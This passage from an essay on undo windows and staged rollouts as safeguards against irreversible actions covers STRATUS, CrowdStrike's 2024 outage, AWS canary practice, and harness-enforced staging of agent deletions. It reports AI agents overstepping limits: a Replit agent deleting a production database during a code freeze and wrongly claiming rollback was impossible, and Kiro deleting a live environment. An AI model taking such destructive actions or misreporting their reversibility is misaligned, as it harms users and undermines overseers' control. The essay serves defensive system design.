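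Damage confinement is for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. The user might let the agent read email but not send it. The prototype decides which passwords to release by searching the user's request for service names, so a request about Slack doesn't release the bank password. This is crude, but something like it could have helped PocketOS. GoEX is also meant to give the agent's code only the files it needs, and the Railway token was in a file the task didn't require.

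GoEX is evidence that such a system can be built, but Patil and colleagues report no measurements, so it is unclear how well it works. Model-written reversals can also be wrong in ways that testing misses. For example, a model that wrongly assumes backups survive the deletion of a volume may write "restore from backup" as the reverse action. Its miniature test copy could contain the same error, and the test would pass.

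### STRATUS and its measure of "worse"

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, took the decision to undo away from the model. STRATUS repairs faults in cloud systems without a person. One agent detects faults and another diagnoses them, and neither can change anything. A third carries out repairs, and a fourth undoes them. A repair proceeds as follows:

1. STRATUS records the state of the system and how severe its problems are.
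2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands, during which no other agent may change the system.
3. STRATUS measures the severity again.
4. If the severity is the same or lower, STRATUS keeps the changes. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

The severity of a state s is

μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service commitments (such as a promised response time), and L the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe.

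STRATUS compares only the severity before and after a repair. In one of the paper's examples, moving programs off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, installing a faulty software version raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS undoes the change and the severity returns to 15. Since each repair ends at or below the severity where it began, a series of repairs can't end above the original level. This proof assumes that undo restores the recorded state exactly and that no other agent changes the system during the repair.

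STRATUS keeps a stack of the commands it has run, with the earlier state of each object they changed. The undo agent reverses these commands from last to first, following a fixed procedure that involves no judgment. STRATUS refuses commands that it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can. For instance, if the repair agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS can move the file to a backup volume instead.

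Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o, now an old model, on two sets of simulated cloud failures. The table shows the share of problems STRATUS solved with and without its main features.

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Several attempts, no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| Several attempts, with undo | 69.2% | 50.0% |

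The best competing agent with the same model solved 46.2% of the AIOpsLab problems and 9.2% of the ITBench problems. STRATUS was slower and more expensive, taking about 13.5 minutes and costing $0.88 per AIOpsLab problem, compared with under 4 minutes and $0.21.

In AIOpsLab, retrying helped little unless STRATUS first removed the effects of the failed attempt. In ITBench, undo made no difference, because restarting the affected programs was enough to clear eight of the problems. The evidence for undo is therefore six additional problems solved in one small benchmark. The tests also counted only successful repairs, so they don't show how much harm undo prevented.

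The bigger limitation for mistaken intentions is that μ includes only harm that shows up immediately. In one AIOpsLab problem, every container looked healthy while 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS detected the failure only because it also sends test requests before it declares a repair finished. Deleting report-v1 would trigger no alert until the billing program ran that night. If STRATUS treated the deletion as a repair, it would find the severity unchanged and keep the deletion.

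Several 2026 systems build on these ideas. *Planarian* (2026) combines snapshots of the agent's sandbox with compensating actions for remote services. *POLAR* (2026) criticizes STRATUS for recording how to undo an action only as it carries the action out. POLAR looks for a reverse sequence before each call and rejects calls that it rates too hard to reverse. This safeguard therefore depends partly on a judgment made before the action, and a false belief can still distort that judgment.

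### Where the false belief returns

An agent can be wrong about whether an action can be undone. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent on the coding platform Replit had deleted his production database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. By his account, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database, but he tried the rollback anyway and it worked.

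Mistaking an irreversible action for a reversible one does more harm than the opposite error, because the agent has less reason to hesitate. The mistake is easy to make. Whether closing a browser tab is reversible, for example, depends on details that an agent would rarely check. Waghmare and Sufi closed tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text in a rich-text editor.

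Researchers also disagree about which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft, and most of the rest were stricter.

A system's default therefore matters when it has no information about how to undo an action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that assumes a tool has no side effects if it can't find a compensating action. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier treats an unknown tool as irreversible and asks for approval. Their default leads to more interruptions, but RAC's makes the system wrongly assume there is nothing to undo when an unknown tool does have side effects.

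An agent may also be able to delete the backups needed to undo its actions. At PocketOS, one token gave access to both the data and its backups, and Grigorev's automated snapshots disappeared with his database. In both cases, the platform's delete command also removed the backups, so the agent didn't have to target them separately.

Finally, the agent itself may decide when to undo. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives an agent a rollback tool and tells it to use the tool when, for example, it comes to believe that its approach rests on a wrong assumption. This suits an agent that knows it is stuck. An agent that still believes a wrong assumption has no reason to call the tool. This is consistent with the YoloFS runs in which the agent reverted nothing and nearly always left harm behind.

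### An undo that the agent cannot switch off

The platform that holds the data should therefore enforce a delay during which deletions can be undone, whatever the agent believes. The delay has to cover every way an agent can delete something. Railway's 48-hour window didn't protect PocketOS because the API bypassed it. The agent's login must not be able to shorten the window, empty the trash or delete backups. Administrators who need those powers can use a separate login that isn't stored where the agent works.

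A person also has to hear about the deletion. Railway now emails the account holder a link to cancel it, which works as long as somebody reads the email and the agent doesn't manage the inbox. The platform's reply to the agent should also give the date of removal. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported a fault to Railway after repeatedly deleting volumes that still appeared in the list. The volumes were still in their 48-hour window before removal. An agent could likewise conclude that the deletion had failed and look for a more forceful way to delete them.

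### What undo costs and what it cannot reach

Keeping deleted data takes storage. A company that deletes 50 GB a day holds an extra 100 GB if it keeps everything for two days, and 1,500 GB if it keeps everything for thirty. Someone who deletes files because a disk is full has to wait for the space or ask an administrator to release it. STRATUS also has to keep other agents from changing the system during a repair.

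Privacy law limits how long the undo window can be. In many cases, European data protection law gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data without undue delay. A 48-hour window is unlikely to cause trouble, but keeping backups for years might. Restoring an old snapshot can also bring back records that the company had properly erased, so the company needs to keep a list of past erasures and repeat them after every restore.

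Some effects can't be undone, however long the undo window is. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact undo: a complete copy of the earlier state exists, someone has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A leaked password fails the last condition. Replacing the password prevents further use, but it doesn't recover files that somebody has already copied with it. The same applies to a confidential email sent to the wrong person. A mail program can give the user a short undo by holding messages for a minute before sending them, but after that the recipient may have read the email.

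Undo also doesn't prevent harm that happens before someone uses it. PocketOS recovered its data, but the rental companies had already spent Saturday without their bookings. If an agent puts the wrong prices in an online shop, the owner can restore the old price list in seconds, but by then some customers may have paid the wrong price.

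## Applying a change in stages

In a staged rollout, engineers apply a change to a small part of a system first and widen it only if measurements stay normal. For example, a shop can limit the damage from a pricing mistake by showing a new price list to one visitor in a hundred for the first hour. If the prices are wrong, 99% of that hour's visitors still see the right ones, and the owner can withdraw the list before anyone else sees it. Engineers often call the first group a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Because the first stage shows what a change does to real machines and customers, it can reveal a fault that neither its author nor any reviewer has thought of.

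In July 2024, a company that tested its software in several ways did not release one kind of update in stages. No AI agent was involved, but the people who released the update held a false belief, and their checks relied on it.

### The missing twenty-first input

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of the program runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company sends out new versions of the program and, separately, small configuration files with rules for detecting the latest attacks.

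In February 2024, a new version of CrowdStrike's program added a type of rule for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a definitions file stated that each rule of this type could check 21 inputs, but the program on the customer's computer supplied only 20. Any rule that checked the 21st would make the program read past the end of the list of inputs and crash Windows.

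CrowdStrike ran twelve automated test cases and a stress test, then released four rules to customers in March and April. None of this revealed the fault, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the program never had to look up the missing input.

On 19 July CrowdStrike added two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The Content Validator, a program that checked rules before release, was also built for 21 inputs, so it approved a rule that no customer's computer could run safely. Counting the inputs that the sensor supplied would have exposed the mismatch, and CrowdStrike has since added this check to the tool that builds the sensor.

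CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. The update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*, and disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it, but the others had already crashed. The number of Falcon installations online took ten days to return to about 99% of its earlier level.

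### Why it reached everyone at once

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program in stages, first on its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. The configuration files skipped these stages. They contain data rather than program code and are used to respond quickly to new threats. The July rules, however, were only meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques, so a delay of a few hours would probably have done little harm.

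CrowdStrike says it was confident enough to release the rules because of the stress test in March, the validator's approval and the success of the earlier rules. None of these showed whether the program could read a 21st input. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that CrowdStrike relied on the validator instead of testing how the updates behaved on real machines.

Releasing the rule to even a dozen Windows computers first would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because the crash came the next time Windows reported the kind of activity the rule covered and did not require an unusual setup. But a staged rollout tests only what the current change makes the system do. Releasing the March and April rules in stages would not have revealed the fault, since it was present on every machine but no rule had yet triggered it.

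CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small first group and then to a series of larger groups, called rings. After each ring, the company waits and collects data before it continues or rolls the update back. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), by July 2025 it had automated this process and customers could set separate schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems. The program can also detect when a computer keeps crashing and switch to a safe mode by itself.

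### How a staged rollout works

Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three things a company needs: a way to apply the change to part of a service, a way to judge whether the change is good or bad, and a link from that judgment to the release process. The link matters because a screen full of errors doesn't stop a rollout if nobody is watching it. A typical rollout goes as follows:

1. The release system applies the change to a small first group and leaves all other machines on the old version.
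2. It compares health measures, such as crashes, response times and completed orders, between the two groups.
3. It waits until the first group has had enough time and enough use for faults to appear.
4. If the measures stay normal, it repeats the process with a larger group. If they get worse, it stops and restores the old version, or alerts a person.

Graphite, a maker of code-review software, quotes AWS's waiting times for its own services. In a typical release, AWS waits at least an hour after the smallest stage, at least 12 hours after the first group of regions (each a set of data centres in one part of the world), and two to four hours after each later group. A faulty change could look safe when few people are using the service, so the system also waits for a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function. Within a region, AWS avoids changing more than one availability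 zone (a separate group of data centres) at a time.

Each stage can reveal different faults. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* recommends looking for gross failures, such as five times as many crashes, in the first few hours. Subtler effects become measurable only when the change has reached 10% or 50% of users.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a central service at Google that evaluates changes for many teams. It analyses key measures automatically and often configures the analysis itself. This helps guard against mistaken intentions, because the person who made the change doesn't have to foresee how it might go wrong.

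Waze, the navigation app, estimated that staged releases could prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, gives this figure without a comparison group, and it is several years old. It still suggests that most incidents at a company that stages its releases may need some other safeguard.

### How large the first group has to be

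Suppose a fault appears on a share p of all machines, and the first group contains n machines chosen at random. Each machine is free of the fault with probability 1 − p, and all n are free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one machine reveals the fault is therefore

P(detected) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of machines with the fault | First group of 10 | First group of 100 | First group of 1,000 |
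|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The CrowdStrike fault belongs in or near the first row, where one machine is enough to detect the fault. A fault on one machine in a thousand would need a first group of about 3,000 for a 95% chance of detection. A fault that rare can still matter, because a company with a million machines would have a thousand broken ones after the full release.

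The formula overstates the chance of catching a fault. It assumes that the first group resembles the rest, but a company's own computers may all be new and run the same software. It also assumes that a single failure is enough to raise the alarm. Suppose 1% of machines crash on an ordinary day, and the system halts a release when at least three of the first 100 crash. It will catch the 2% fault only about 58% of the time instead of 87%, and will also halt about 8% of harmless releases.

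A larger first group would reduce both kinds of error, but a bad change would harm more people. In advice relayed by New Relic, Google's Štěpán Davidovič describes balancing the size of the first group, the waiting time and the choice of measures. Adding measures can catch more faults but also produces more false alarms.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

AWS's waiting times apply to changes that go through its release process. An agent that works directly on a live system can bypass such a process, and something like this may have happened at AWS in December 2025.

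The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent Kiro to make certain changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and nobody else had to approve the change, although AWS normally requires such approval.

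Amazon replied that user error, not AI, caused the interruption. It said someone had misconfigured an access role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

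The newspaper described a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in the company.

Both accounts of the December outage can be largely true. Narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion, whoever proposed it. But the permissions explain only how the agent was able to delete the environment, and Amazon's reply does not address why the agent chose to. Neither side has published the agent's reasoning, so it isn't clear whether the agent misjudged how long rebuilding would take, what else depended on the environment, or something else.

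After the incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production. The engineers could also have staged the repair by having the agent build the new environment beside the old one and send it a small share of the requests, then keeping the old environment until the new one had carried the full load for a while. If the old environment is deleted first, engineers can't compare the new one with it or switch back.

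### Amazon's outages in March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week. In one, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours.

NDTV reports figures from internal documents obtained by Business Insider. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in the outage on 5 March, which followed a change that had bypassed the formal documentation and approval process. In an incident on 2 March, to which Amazon's AI assistant Q had contributed, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. That incident led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders.

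A briefing note for a meeting about the outages mentioned a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius". Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the note listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. According to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions of the note, someone removed that reference before the meeting.

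Amazon disputes that AI-written code caused any of these outages, and says the newspaper has corrected some of its first claims. It says the incidents were unrelated and only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls this user error and adds that its own systems let the error spread further than they should have.

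If that account is right, the engineer made a mistake in Reason's sense, by carrying out a plan as intended when the plan was based on old information. Checking the change against the wiki would only have confirmed the plan. Amazon's remark about the spread of the error is a good argument for staging, since applying a change to a small group first can show that advice is wrong even when everyone involved believes it.

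The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a Financial Times report that the new rules required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. However, Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement.

Several outlets, including The Safety Mag in *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, also described a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers, including ordering and payments. NDTV reported that two people have to review each change, the engineer has to document it in an approval tool, and an automated system enforces Amazon's central reliability rules. As reported, these rules depend on which system an engineer changes and apply with or without AI, so they could be consistent with Amazon's denial of special rules for engineers who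 use AI tools.

The reset directly addresses the outage of 5 March, because the change behind it had skipped the approval process. It protects less well against the outdated wiki, because two reviewers who trusted the page would both approve a change based on it.

### Faults that pass every stage

Some faults appear only after the last waiting period. The wait, like an undo window, has to be long enough to include the event that triggers the fault, such as a monthly billing run.

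Other faults do harm that health measures don't record. If the prices in a shop's new price list are too low, its servers still respond normally and completed orders may rise, so an automatic comparison would favour the faulty version. The shop would need to measure its profit per order to notice.

Staging also fails when a change can damage something the first group shares with everyone else. David Loker of the code-review company CodeRabbit told Nolan about AI-generated code that looked valid but made false assumptions about the company's system and would have taken down the production database. Running such code on one server in a hundred offers little protection if all hundred use the same database.

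Engineers can't split a single object, such as that database, and remove a small part first, but they can sometimes stage its removal over time. For example, they could block access to report-v1 for a few days before deleting it. The billing program would fail on the first night, and they could restore access in seconds. AWS recommends a similar method for software, in which a setting turns a new feature on or off without a new release.

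The agent's original false belief can also affect which measures it chooses. An agent that believes the report-v1 branch is abandoned might define success as fewer old branches and a repository that still compiles. Both measures will look good after it deletes the branch. It has no reason to include failed billing runs, because it doesn't know that billing is connected to the branch. Someone other than the agent should therefore choose the health measures, and these should cover systems the agent wasn't asked to change. A company-wide count of failed jobs is a good start, since it would include the billing program without anyone having to think of it.

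### Staging an agent's own actions

Companies already release AI-written code in stages. CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for delivery restaurants, releases over 80% of its service updates this way, and over 95% of those to its most critical services. Dauginis and Chen write in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that careful human inspection has so far kept the quality of the company's code from falling, but they expect companies to need lighter safeguards as AI writes more code.

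Such a system checks code on its way to production, so when an agent deletes branches or changes accounts by itself, the harness would have to provide the stages. Suppose the agent wants to delete thirty branches because none has changed in eight months. The harness could let it delete ten, pause overnight while an independent monitor watches for failed jobs, and let it delete the other twenty in the morning if nothing has gone wrong.

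Staging is better at exposing a bad rule than a single exception to a good one. If report-v1 is the only one of the thirty branches still in use, a random first ten has a one-in-three chance of including it. If programs still use six of the thirty, the chance that the first ten include at least one of them is about 93%. When report-v1 is among the other twenty, a successful first stage may make everyone more confident about deleting it.

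The harness should pick the first ten branches at random. An agent asked to choose might start with the ones it is surest about, which would make the first stage safer but less informative about the rest. The pause must end while the company can still restore the deleted branches.

The harness has to count deletions across the whole session, because with only a per-command limit, the agent could issue three commands in a row. The harness also has to enforce the pause itself. Some tasks can't stop halfway. If an agent renames a field that thirty programs share, changing ten of them first may break their connection with the other twenty, unless the engineers have already made both names work.

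### What waiting costs

Given the waiting times AWS describes, a release with one small first stage, a first group of regions and five later groups takes at least 23 to 33 hours. Meanwhile, the company runs two versions side by side, and customers in the last group wait about a day for an improvement that may have nothing wrong with it. An agent that could have finished thirty deletions in a minute loses much of the advantage of its speed if it has to pause overnight.

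Delay does the most harm when the change fixes a security flaw that attackers are already using. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, and attackers break into one unprotected computer every hour. Delaying the fix for 24 hours then allows about 24 break-ins. If one such fix in a thousand crashes every computer, releasing each fix to all of them at once causes ten crashes per fix on average. If a break-in is as bad as a crash, the 24-hour delay does more harm than it prevents.

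Applying the fix to only 100 computers for the first hour would allow only about one extra break-in and would still catch nearly every fault as severe as CrowdStrike's. For an urgent fix, the company should therefore keep the first stage and shorten the later waits. It would have to accept a greater risk from faults that take a day to appear, and be ready to roll the fix back if one does.
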